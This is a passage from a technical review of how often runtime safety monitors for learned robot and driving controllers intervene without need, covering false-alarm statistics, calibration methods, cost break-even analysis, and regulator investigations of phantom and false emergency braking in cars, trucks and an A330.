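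High rates are much easier to establish. The monitor with a rate of 0.036 an hour would produce about 36 events in 1,000 hours, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.025 to 0.050 an hour. Engineers would know within weeks that its rate was far above one in 100,000 hours. It is far harder to show that a monitor almost never brakes dangerously without need. Terrosi and colleagues similarly consider it infeasible to show by simple road testing that a self-driving car matches or substantially outperforms human drivers on crashes.

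The same rule applies to time steps and episodes, but it is easier to misuse there. Three million independent tests without a false alarm would support a bound of one in a million on the false-alarm rate. Three million consecutive time steps, which take only 83 hours at ten steps a second, are much weaker evidence because images a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. For episodes, 1,000 independent simulated trips without an alarm support a bound of 0.3% per trip, but only for the mix of trips in the simulation.

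An event-free record also shows little about how close the system came to an event. *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from the air traffic service providers' association CANSO, describes several years without an accident as reassuring but of limited use for understanding the risks that people manage every day. A monitor's log could include how close each reading came to the trigger. If many readings nearly reached it, the event-free record may have depended on luck or an easy route.

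### After a software update

The 300,000 hours apply to one combination of monitor, controller and operating conditions. If the controller changes, engineers do not have to recheck the monitor's own logic, but they do have to remeasure the nuisance rate and the share of demands caught, because the controller determines which situations the monitor encounters. Guerin and colleagues likewise treat measurements of a monitor's performance as valid only for a specific model and operational design domain.

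Terrosi and colleagues measured this effect by pairing one unchanged monitor with five versions of the same neural network. Between the least and most trained versions, the false-alarm rate doubled from 0.004 to 0.008 per step in the two settings with extra vehicles and hardly changed in the other two. They did not analyse the cause in detail, but they suggest that a controller could learn bold manoeuvres that make the monitor brake even though the controller would have completed them safely.

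The monitor's ability to prevent crashes also changed. Averaged over all traffic settings, further training reduced the network's own crashes from 0.60 to 0.42 per kilometre between the second and fifth versions. But with the monitor switched on, crashes rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre, because the remaining hazards were harder for the monitor to handle. If the monitor had still prevented the same share of crashes, the rate would have fallen to 0.107. The simulated car was unrealistically unsafe, and Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their figures to carry over to real vehicles. The experiment does show that further training can increase crashes with the monitor on even when it reduces the network's own crashes, so a safety argument cannot assume that rates measured before retraining still hold.

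The cautious approach after an update is to restart the count at zero. A company that releases new software every month would then have to collect 300,000 hours each month, which takes about 410 cars driving nonstop. If only the monitor has changed, engineers can save time by running old sensor recordings through the new version and counting its alarms. This doesn't work as well for a new control policy, because it would have driven differently and produced different recordings. To count any of the earlier hours, engineers then have to argue that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

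### Silent running

Companies can also accumulate test hours by running the monitor silently, so that it logs each intervention it would have made without acting. A false alarm then cannot cause an unnecessary emergency stop. Events are also easier to label, because the car continues under the policy and engineers can see whether a collision follows.

Terrosi and colleagues used a version of this method. They recorded drives without the monitor, then replayed them and logged its alarms without letting it brake. They enabled automatic braking only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, to see whether the monitor could prevent it. If the monitor had been able to brake throughout, a false alarm could have slowed the car early and kept it from meeting the hazard they wanted to test. They counted every alarm before the last two seconds as false, so an early alarm about a real danger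 also raised the false-alarm rate.

Silent tests on public roads are harder to interpret, because an unproven policy usually needs a safety driver. If the driver takes over just after a silent alarm, the engineers again don't know what the policy would have done, and takeovers are most likely in the doubtful cases. A company could avoid this by fitting silent monitors to ordinary cars with human drivers, where test hours accumulate quickly. But the resulting data would show how often the monitor would override people, and a learned policy may drive differently.

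Silent running cannot show what an intervention would have caused. The log contains no rear-end crashes from unnecessary braking, and Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge this omission in their own set-up. The number of alarms may also differ, because a car that brakes at the first alarm follows a different path from one that drives on. In Kuchar's terms, silent running provides evidence for the horizontal axis, the outcome without an intervention. Evidence for the vertical axis has to come from tests in which the monitor brakes the car, either in simulation or on a closed track with another vehicle behind.

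## What tests on learned policies have measured

Researchers have tested monitors for learned systems mostly in simulation, which lets them measure both how often unneeded interventions happen and how much harm these interventions do.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

In 2022, Guerin and colleagues proposed three measures for monitors that check a learned perception system, such as a pedestrian detector. They rest on two scores. The safety return $R^S$ falls when the system enters a dangerous state, and the mission return $R^M$ rises as the system makes progress with its task. Averaged over the operational design domain, the measures are:

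$$\text{safety gain} = R^S_{\text{monitored}} - R^S_{\text{alone}}$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = R^S_{\text{perfect}} - R^S_{\text{monitored}}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = R^M_{\text{alone}} - R^M_{\text{monitored}}$$

"Alone" means the learned system without a monitor, and "perfect" means a system whose perception makes no errors. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system, so their sum should be the same for every monitor tested on the same data.

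For example, suppose a detector makes errors on 200 of 1,000 images, and a monitor raises an alarm on 150 of those 200 and on 80 of the 800 images the detector got right. In the simplest scoring, each undetected error loses one safety point and each alarm on a correct image loses one mission point. Averaged over all 1,000 images, the safety gain is then 0.15, the residual hazard 0.05 and the availability cost 0.08. Dividing the safety gain by the share of images with errors gives a 75% detection rate, and dividing the availability cost by the share of correct images gives a 10% false-alarm rate.

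Scoring a monitor on single images can make it look much better than it is. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency brake and a learned pedestrian detector, and had a pedestrian step out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times, with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or detections changed implausibly from one frame to the next.

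The monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065 when it was scored on individual images. When it was scored on what happened to the car, it prevented half of the accidents but reduced availability by 80%. Accidents occurred in 15% of runs without the monitor. Availability fell this far partly because a stopped car stayed stopped for the rest of the run, so one early false alarm could eliminate most of the driving time. A car that can resume driving after a false alarm would lose less availability, and ordinary traffic has fewer image faults.

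Unneeded interventions can also reduce safety. In another test by Guerin and colleagues, a drone chose an emergency landing site from a camera image, and a monitor rejected sites that seemed to contain roads or buildings. If no site was left, the drone cut its motors and came down by parachute wherever it was. The safety gain was 0.805 when they scored each candidate site separately, but 0.108 when they scored the place where the drone would land. In some cases the gain was negative, because the monitor had rejected a good site and the alternatives were worse.

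The measures can also reveal a monitor that causes few false alarms because it detects almost nothing. Salvi and colleagues built a monitor that uses readable "fuzzy" rules to predict, from the weather, the time of day and image quality, when a camera system will miss a car. They compared it with four other monitors on street images. The table gives their results for hazardous errors, meaning misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead.

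| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor had by far the lowest availability cost, but its safety gain was zero because it caught none of the hazardous errors. By this measure, all of its alarms were unneeded. These figures do not support the abstract's claim that it increased safety more than competing monitors did. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to having already excluded the conditions in which the camera system was unreliable, which left only about a dozen hazardous errors in roughly 2,300 images. The neural network caught most of these errors, but it also raised unneeded alarms on 77% of all images.

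Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total in every row, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057. Either the monitors were not tested on the same images or the calculation contains an error, so small differences between the rows mean little.

### Setting the threshold on successful runs

Monitors for robot policies usually compute a score that rises as a run goes wrong and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Many recent monitors set this threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses a sample of successful runs to limit false alarms.

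*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) set the alarm threshold for each task at the highest score reached in 19 successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a one in 20, or 5%, chance of ranking first and triggering a false alarm. This argument works for any kind of score, but limiting the chance to 1% takes at least 99 successful runs, and 0.1% takes at least 999.

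Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, proved a bound of this kind for policies that plan several actions ahead. Their score adds up how much each new plan conflicts with the previous one, since a policy whose plans keep conflicting is likely to fail. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) varies the threshold during the run, because scores drift even in successful runs.

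In both cases the bound applies to a whole run, so a robot that continuously repeats a 30-second task could have six false alarms an hour and still meet a 5% bound.

The limit also holds only on average over the calibration samples that the researchers might have drawn. With 19 calibration runs, there is about a 14% chance that the threshold's true false-alarm rate is above 10%. A small test may not reveal this. The surgical study tested each task on 20 further successful runs, and even if none of them had raised a false alarm, that would only rule out rates above about 14%.

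Conformal calibration on successful runs does not guarantee that the monitor detects failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy the bound on false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) states this limit for its monitor, which raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its actions are uncertain. Requiring both signs avoids some false alarms, but a guarantee about failures would need data from failed runs. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), Agia and colleagues' monitor has the same limit.

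Engineers can calibrate on failures instead, but then they lose the limit on false alarms. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, used 50 simulated flights that became unsafe to calibrate a warning for test pilots. Their method limits the share of unsafe flights in which no warning comes at least a quarter of a second ahead. They also measured how often safe flights passed without a warning, but the method does not guarantee that share.

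The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. If a robot moves to a room with different lighting, its scores may rise even though it still completes its tasks, and the false-alarm rate can then exceed the limit. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates a monitor for robot policies whose conditions change after deployment.

### When stopping a robot is worth the cost

Even a monitor that keeps to its false-alarm limit may do more harm than good when its alarms trigger an intervention. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this with RESCUE, their replay method for simulated robot arms, which compares what different responses to the same alarm would have achieved.

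One study used two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The simulated arms performed tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and from LIBERO-Plus, a version that adds disturbances such as sensor noise. Of 1,562 episodes, 262 failed. The researchers saved the full state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps, then restored these states and ran them forward under different responses, producing 128,340 simulated branches. In 3,000 checks, a restored run reproduced the recorded movements exactly.

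One response to an alarm was to let the policy continue. Another was a scripted recovery, in which the arm froze, released whatever it might be holding, drew back and returned control to the policy. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on LIBERO-Plus. Only 14 of these failures had any saved state from which the policy, if left to continue, had at least a 50% chance of success by a cautious estimate. The number rose to 34 when the scripted recovery was also available. In the other 32, neither response would have offered that chance, however early the alarm came.

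Alarms also tended to come late. Among the 14 failures, the last state with an even chance of recovery came at a median of step 44 of 220. A simple monitor, which counted the time since the arm last moved appreciably, raised its alarms on failures at step 133 on average. Alarms at random times would also have come too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, so the monitor's timing was not necessarily unusually poor.

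If an attempt can no longer succeed, the robot can save the remaining time by stopping, resetting and starting again. To find out when this is worthwhile, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured all penalties in units of one reset. Each step has a penalty of $c$, set so that a typical successful episode totals 0.1.

Suppose a share $p$ of attempts fail, the monitor detects a share $d$ of those failures, and it raises the alarm at step $t_d$ instead of letting the run fail at step $T_f$. The robot would have needed a reset after the failure anyway, so the early stop saves only running time. The average saving per attempt is

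$$p\,d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)$$

A false alarm interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded. The robot then needs a reset it would not otherwise have needed, and it has to do the task again, at an expected cost of $C$. It saves only the rest of the interrupted run, from the false alarm at step $t_{fa}$ to the point $T_s$ at which the run would have finished. If the monitor raises false alarms in a share $f$ of successful attempts, the average loss per attempt is

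$$(1-p)\,f\,\left[\,1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_{fa})\,\right]$$

Setting the saving equal to the loss gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_{fa})}$$

Stopping on an alarm is better than never intervening only below this rate. The table gives the values for the movement-based monitor on LIBERO-Plus, with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

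| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that fail, $p$ | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| Length of a failed run, $T_f$ (steps) | 220 | 220 |
| Median length of a successful run (steps) | 97 | 112 |
| Cost of a run of median length (resets) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cost of completing a task without intervening, $C$ (resets) | 0.2972 | 0.2551 |
| Share of failures detected, $d$ | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Mean alarm step in failures, $t_d$ | 133.0 | 129.3 |
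| Mean step of false alarms, $t_{fa}$ | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| Mean natural length of runs with a false alarm, $T_s$ (steps) | 116.00 | 128.87 |
| **Break-even false-alarm rate, $f^*$** | **1.01%** | **0.45%** |
| **Realised false-alarm rate, $f$** | **7.25%** | **7.04%** |

For OpenVLA-OFT, an early stop saves 87 steps on average, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm adds the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, as much as 14 early stops save. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would stop about 121 of the 137 failures early, saving 11 resets. It would also interrupt about 63 of the 863 otherwise successful attempts, adding 78 resets. The net increase is 67 resets, or 0.084 for each of the roughly 800 completed tasks. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues obtained nearly the same figure, 0.0835, by summing over individual episodes, with a 95% range of 0.029 to 0.139.

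A better detector would help only to a limited extent. If an ideal detector caught every failure at the first step, the break-even rate would be 2.8–3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% for π0.5. The common 5% target is above both ranges, so even an ideal detector that met it exactly would do worse than never intervening.

### Target rates and good detection scores

The actual false-alarm rates often differed from the target. The largest gap came from a monitor that uses OpenVLA-OFT's internal signals and is based on an earlier detector called SAFE. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set its threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but in the test it gave them in 26.5%, averaged over three training runs. Using it required about half a reset more per completed task than never intervening. The test used tasks held out from the monitor's training, which probably explains much of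 the gap. But the movement-based monitor also exceeded its target, by about two percentage points, on tasks that were not held out.

A low false-alarm rate did not ensure a benefit. One monitor for the policy π0.5 sampled several possible actions at each point and measured how much they differed. Its actual false-alarm rate was only 2.3%, low enough for an otherwise ideal detector to be worth using. But using the monitor was still estimated to be slightly worse than never intervening, because it missed some failures and detected others late.

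Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues judged 15 pairings of a monitor with a set of test runs by five common measures of detection and timing. The monitors passed in 61 of the 75 resulting verdicts. They passed none of the 15 tests of whether acting on the alarms led to smaller losses than never intervening. These counts are descriptive because the measures are related and the test sets overlap.

The detection scores were high partly because every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, while successful runs ended earlier. Each score is the probability that a failed run ranks above a successful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Ranking runs by length alone gave a score of 1. When the researchers looked only at an early part of each run, the movement-based monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

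A rule that used no sensors and stopped every unfinished OpenVLA-OFT run at step 168 did better on cost. Its cost was only 0.0038 resets per task higher than that of never intervening, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also tried choosing each monitor's threshold to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5%. In five of eight cases, the chosen threshold produced no alarms in the test.

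### When failures are more common or more costly

The result against intervening applies only to policies that rarely fail. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements. The monitor based on SAFE then led to fewer resets per completed task than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The largest reduction was 0.0431 resets per completed task, in an evaluation where 34% of attempts failed. The failure rate therefore matters here for the same reason that the frequency of demands matters on the road.

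More failures raise the break-even false-alarm rate less than one might expect. The new attempt after a reset is also more likely to fail, so interrupting a successful attempt does more harm. With stronger noise, 58% of attempts failed, but the break-even rate for an ideal detector was still only about 10% of successful attempts. The movement-based monitor had a false-alarm rate of 9.7% in this test, yet it required 0.26 more resets per task than never intervening.

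The study assumed its penalty values rather than measuring them on working robots, though its conclusion about the movement-based monitor and OpenVLA-OFT held across a tenfold variation in the penalty for time. A bigger limitation is that all 262 failures were timeouts in simulation, so a missed failure wasted time but caused no damage or injury. Physical robots may also add delays and recovery work that the simulator lacks.

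If each failed OpenVLA-OFT run also did damage equivalent to one reset, and every correct alarm came in time to prevent it, the break-even rate would rise from 1% to about 11%, and the movement-based monitor, at 7.25%, would be worth using. The acceptable rate could be much higher still for a car, where a failure can kill, but an unneeded emergency stop can also cause injuries, which a reset in this study cannot. The 1% figure therefore does not apply to road vehicles, but engineers can adapt the formula if they include the harm from both failures and unneeded stops and check how often alarms come in time.

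Responding to the same alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a full reset reduced the added harm by a factor of 3 to 13, but this was not enough to show a benefit on the two stronger policies.

### Stopping when a safety certificate fails

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a protective stop on failures that involve leaving a safe region. A barrier certificate gives each state a nonnegative number that is at least 1 outside the safe region. If the number is not expected to rise from one step to the next, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most the number's starting value. For example, a robot that starts at 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of leaving.

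Engineers can train a neural network to produce such a certificate, but it may be wrong, or stop being right when conditions change. The monitor of Cao and colleagues checks it by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets at each step that the certificate's number will rise:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\left[\,1 + \lambda_t\,(B_{t+1} - B_t)\,\right]$$

Here $M_t$ is the current stake, $B_t$ is the certificate's number, and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets from earlier steps. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an alarm raised when the stake reaches ten times its original value therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 10% per run. The method needs no calibration runs.

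A false alarm here means an alarm raised when the certificate is valid, which is different from a nuisance intervention. In one simulated system, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid, and the monitor raised alarms in 47% of a million runs. These alarms were correct, but stopping the system in response would have been a nuisance intervention, because none of the runs left the safe region, with or without a stop.

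They then tested π0.5 on three simulated tabletop tasks with six kinds of fault, such as rotated movement commands or a constant force on the hand. A run counted as unsafe if the robot left a box-shaped workspace. After an alarm, the robot stopped moving and locked its joints. In 180 runs with faults, stopping the robot reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 (46.11%) to 19 (10.56%). The number of completed tasks fell from 12 (6.67%) to 10 (5.56%).

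Cao and colleagues describe this as giving up task completion for safety. The loss was small because the faults had already prevented most tasks from succeeding. The monitor raised alarms in 137 runs, but only 83 runs left the workspace without the stop, so at least 54 stops were not needed to keep the robot inside. The monitor raised no alarms in the fault-free runs. The study assigns no penalty to stopping or restarting a task, so its results do not show whether the monitor would pass the cost test in RESCUE.

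The 10.56% figure comes from a setting that makes early alarms easier to trigger but raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run. With the standard threshold, 22.22% of runs were unsafe and the share of completed tasks was the same. With a setting that demands more evidence early in a run, 36.11% were unsafe. Some runs left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor could gather enough evidence.

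Correcting the policy helped far more than stopping it. Cao and colleagues used the collected runs to correct the policy's actions. The corrected policy completed 56.11% of the faulty runs, and only 0.56% were unsafe. The share of runs with an alarm fell from 76.11% to 18.33%. They tested the corrected policy from the same starting states, so it might do less well from new ones.

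## What unneeded interventions have done in cars and aircraft

When a car brakes without need, the main danger is usually to the traffic behind it. Suppose the driver behind brakes in exactly the same way, but $\tau$ seconds later. The gap between the two vehicles then shrinks by

$$\text{gap lost} = \tau\,\Delta v$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed the first car loses. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a driver following one second behind has a gap of 29 m. If the car in front loses 15 mph and that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 10 m and there is no collision. If the car in front brakes to a standstill, the driver behind would need 44 m and runs into it. The formula assumes that the vehicle behind can brake as hard as the one in front, which a loaded lorry often can't. A car that has stopped also remains an obstacle in the lane for everyone who arrives later.

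When a cruise control slows for shadows, its record shows how dangerous unneeded braking is, but not how often a separate monitor would brake unnecessarily, because the monitor didn't order the braking.

### Tesla: braking by the driving function

In late 2021 a growing number of Tesla owners complained to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that their cars slowed suddenly on open roads, a problem known as "phantom braking". The agency opened an investigation of 2021–2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars on 16 February 2022. It first estimated that 416,000 cars were affected and later raised the estimate to 695,000. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

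NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical event in which a car at highway speed lost 10–20 mph over one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers reported sunny conditions and shadows on the road. Drivers usually cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lane.

The events happened only while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was engaged. The agency treats them as separate from automatic emergency braking, which stays active whether or not those functions are on and gives audible and visual warnings when it intervenes. The driving function itself therefore caused the events, not a separate monitor overriding it. The agency also does not attribute them to a failed sensor, though it found that some of Tesla's data matched the company's mid-2021 switch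 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

| Period | Complaints to NHTSA |
|---|---|
| To the end of 2021 | 99 |
| 2022 and 2023 together | 1,016 |
| 2024 | 45 |
| 2025 | 19 |
| 2026, to the closing of the case | 3 |
| **Total** | **1,182** |

The figure for 2022 and 2023 is the total minus the counts for the other years, assuming that all of these are counts of complaints to the agency. The early counts are not fully consistent. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), which opened the case, gives 354 complaints, while the closing document gives 314 for the same date.

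NHTSA closed the case because it saw little evidence of a hazard. The braking did not move the cars sideways in their lanes or reduce the distance to following vehicles enough to cause a collision. Reports had also become rare. The agency adds that closing the case does not rule out a safety defect.

The arithmetic above supports the agency's view of the hazard. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, a loss of 10–20 mph shortens the gap by 7–13 m, which is dangerous mainly for someone following very closely. The complaints are better evidence of how often the braking caused crashes than of how often it happened. Tesla and the agency together had about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, and none involved a crash. Since a crash makes an owner more likely to complain, crashes from this kind of braking were probably very rare. But the hazard may have been low partly because drivers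 could press the accelerator within a second or two.

### Freightliner and Honda: braking by a separate monitor

On 26 May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that their automatic emergency braking had activated with no obstacle ahead. This system is a monitor that overrides the driver. NHTSA estimated that the investigation covered 250,000 vehicles from model years 2017 to 2022. According to its *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2023), the braking ranged from a brief, partial application to a full stop in the travel lane. Trucking Dive reported that some drivers described braking near bridges and overhead signs.

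The agency's test centre drove a Freightliner Cascadia towards a steel plate like those used to cover roadwork trenches, and the truck braked hard when it detected the plate. The manufacturer, Daimler Truck North America, replied that the plate did not represent real-world driving. The radar had detected a real object, so this was a nuisance intervention without a fault.

On 23 October 2025 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. By then it had reviewed reports on 347 vehicles. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) states that 24 of the reports involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler said that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by about 5 mph.

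These crash reports are the strongest evidence from road vehicles that a monitor's unneeded braking can injure people, but they are not yet proof. The agency includes any report that "may relate" to the alleged defect, and its summary gives no details of individual crashes, such as who hit whom. The case was still open on 27 April 2026, when the agency sent Daimler another request for information.

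Honda's emergency braking is also a separate monitor. NHTSA began investigating it in February 2022, after owners of some CR-Vs and Accords complained that their cars braked with nothing ahead. Some of these owners reported collisions with minor injuries. In April 2024, NHTSA also upgraded this case to an engineering analysis and widened it to about three million vehicles.

### Cruise and Zoox: cars that drive themselves

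Two other investigations concern cars much more relevant to learned controllers. NHTSA opened a case on Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in December 2022, after reports that Cruise cars had braked hard and been hit from behind by other vehicles. The case also covered cars that became immobilised, which can strand passengers and block a traffic lane. The agency closed it in August 2024, after Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles to update their software.

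In May 2024 the agency opened a similar case on Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In two incidents, a Toyota Highlander fitted with Zoox's driving system had braked suddenly and a motorcyclist had run into the back of it. Both riders had minor injuries. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles for a software update, and the agency closed the case in 2025.

In both cases, the automated driving system as a whole triggered the braking. Such a system may contain its own collision-avoidance layer, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the main planner or a monitor triggered it. Restricting automatic braking has risks too, as in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where Uber had limited its test car's emergency braking partly to avoid unneeded stops.

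### Trucks and cars with a known distance

A field study can measure a rate because the researchers know how far the vehicles drove. *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) followed 150 trucks on their normal commercial routes for up to a year. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the study for NHTSA, with 169 drivers from seven companies. Each truck had one of two commercial systems, which the study identifies only as Company A's and Company B's. A recorder on the windscreen filmed the driver and the road ahead and stored the system's activations.

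The trucks covered 3,245,000 miles, and their systems braked automatically 264 times. Trained reviewers watched the video of each event and sorted the events by whether the driver needed to avoid a crash and whether the radar was tracking a valid object.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking events | 234 | 30 |
| A manoeuvre to avoid a crash was needed | 31% | 60% |
| Valid object, but no such manoeuvre was needed ("advisory") | 68% | 13% |
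| Invalid object, or an object in another lane ("false") | 0.4% (1 event) | 27% (8 events) |

The rate depends heavily on which events count as nuisance interventions. If only the nine false events count, there was one about every 360,000 miles (580,000 km). If advisory braking when no manoeuvre was needed to avoid a crash also counts, there were about 173, or one every 19,000 miles (30,000 km).

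The advisory events were also more forceful. False braking lasted an average of 0.1 seconds for Company A and 0.29 seconds for Company B, and reduced speed by less than 3 mph. Events in the other categories lasted an average of 0.8 to 1.9 seconds and reduced speed by 6 to 11 mph. Counting only false detections would therefore miss most of the unneeded braking that a following driver would notice.

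Converting these figures to hours is less reliable. Grove and colleagues give the total driving time as about 85,000 hours in their summary and 110,000 hours in their methods chapter. They also report that drivers experienced automatic braking about once every 100 hours, but 264 events in 110,000 hours is one every 417 hours. The difference is partly because they gave each driver's rate equal weight in the average, so someone who drove little but had several events counted as much as someone who drove all year.

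None of the 264 braking events was followed by a crash. By the rule of three, this only shows that fewer than about 1.1% of such events lead to one. The recorder had no rear-facing camera, so the study could also have missed close calls behind the truck.

Both systems produced far more mistaken warnings than mistaken braking. They gave 8,604 alerts for stationary objects, and 97% of a sample of 454 were false, often because of overhead structures or objects on a bend. If the trucks had braked for every such alert, they would have braked without need about once every 390 miles. In 2023, NHTSA and FMCSA, the two US agencies responsible for vehicle and truck safety, proposed requiring emergency braking on heavy vehicles. Their proposal, *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices*, notes that none of the systems in the agencies' first round of track tests could brake for a stationary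 vehicle. Newer systems can, so the low rate of false braking in the earlier trucks may not apply to them.

For *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2018) collected data by radio link from 1,021 Cadillacs over nearly 12 million miles. The cars recorded 1.04 events per 10,000 miles, including those in which the system only strengthened the driver's own panic braking. More than half of all events lasted no longer than 0.08 seconds and occurred at 10 mph or less. Events above both limits occurred 0.31 times per 10,000 miles, and 65% of the cars never had one.

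This study had no video, so the researchers looked for unwanted braking by checking whether events recurred at the same place. They found 55 such locations, mostly driveways and car parks, but no two cars had braked at the same one. Flannagan and colleagues conclude that braking caused by features of a location does not seem to be a significant problem. Their evidence is weak, because about a thousand cars spread over 46 states would seldom pass the same bridge or sign. The 1.04 figure is therefore an upper limit on the rate of unneeded events, and the study does not show how far below it the true rate lies.

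### Why complaints do not give a rate

The number of complaints depends on three things that a regulator usually cannot separate:

$$\text{expected reports} = \text{distance driven} \times \text{nuisance rate} \times \text{share of events reported}$$

The reports in the Freightliner case could represent a very small share of the false braking events. Suppose each of the 250,000 trucks drives 60,000 miles a year and brakes for an invalid object once every 360,000 miles, the rate in the Virginia Tech study. The fleet would then have about 42,000 false braking events a year, whereas NHTSA had reviewed reports on 347 trucks in total. The systems differ, so 42,000 illustrates the possible scale and is not an estimate for the Freightliners.

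Most mild events never reach a regulator. A driver may not notice braking that lasts a tenth of a second, and is unlikely to report it. This makes false braking look more dangerous on average than it is. About 7% of the Freightliner reports involve a crash, but the share among all false braking events is probably lower.

Few drivers who complain contact the regulator. Tesla received 25,731 reports of unexpected braking, about 22 times as many as NHTSA did. A single report can also cover many events. One complaint, republished in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11530075*, came from a fleet of more than 700 trucks and described excessive numbers of false emergency braking events and warnings.

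Publicity changes the share of events that people report. In a letter to Tesla dated 4 May 2022, NHTSA (2022) put the number of reports at 758, more than twice the number when it opened the case eleven weeks earlier. In that time Tesla released two software updates meant to reduce the braking. The agency observed that complaints rose around public events such as a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Better software probably explains part of the later fall from hundreds of complaints to three, but owners may also have got used to the problem or lost interest in reporting it.

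Complaint data are more useful for comparing similar vehicles. NHTSA found that three generations of Daimler's own braking system had similar failure rates, while another supplier's system, OnGuard, had a significantly lower claim rate on trucks of the same models and years. These trucks probably did similar work for similar owners, so the difference is unlikely to come only from reporting habits.

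Records from the vehicles would be better still. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), the April letter to Daimler, asks for the speed, duration and maximum braking stored in the truck for the event closest to each reported incident. It also asks for any required false-positive rate, the system's ROC curve and whether the brakes can stay on after the truck has stopped. The stored data can show how severe the reported events were, but not how often unreported ones happen, because the letter asks only for data connected with a complaint or claim.

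NHTSA and FMCSA estimate that emergency braking on heavy vehicles would prevent 16,224 crashes and save 106 lives a year. They say they cannot quantify how false activations would affect safety, and they ask the public for data.

### Aircraft: protections that acted on bad data

In aviation, investigators can often reconstruct an unneeded intervention in detail because the aircraft records its sensor readings and control movements. Two well-known cases involve automatic functions that push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too high. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

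On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it suddenly pitched down, then did so again less than three minutes later. People who were not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. In its 2011 final report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted at least 110 passengers and nine crew members injured, 12 of them seriously, among the 315 people on board.

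One of the aircraft's three air data units had begun to send brief, false spikes, including very high values for the angle of attack. The flight computers compared the three units and normally rejected such values. When they detected a spike, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second spike was present just as that period ended, the computers could accept it as real. They did so, and commanded the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The captain pulled back on his control stick, which at first seemed to have no effect.

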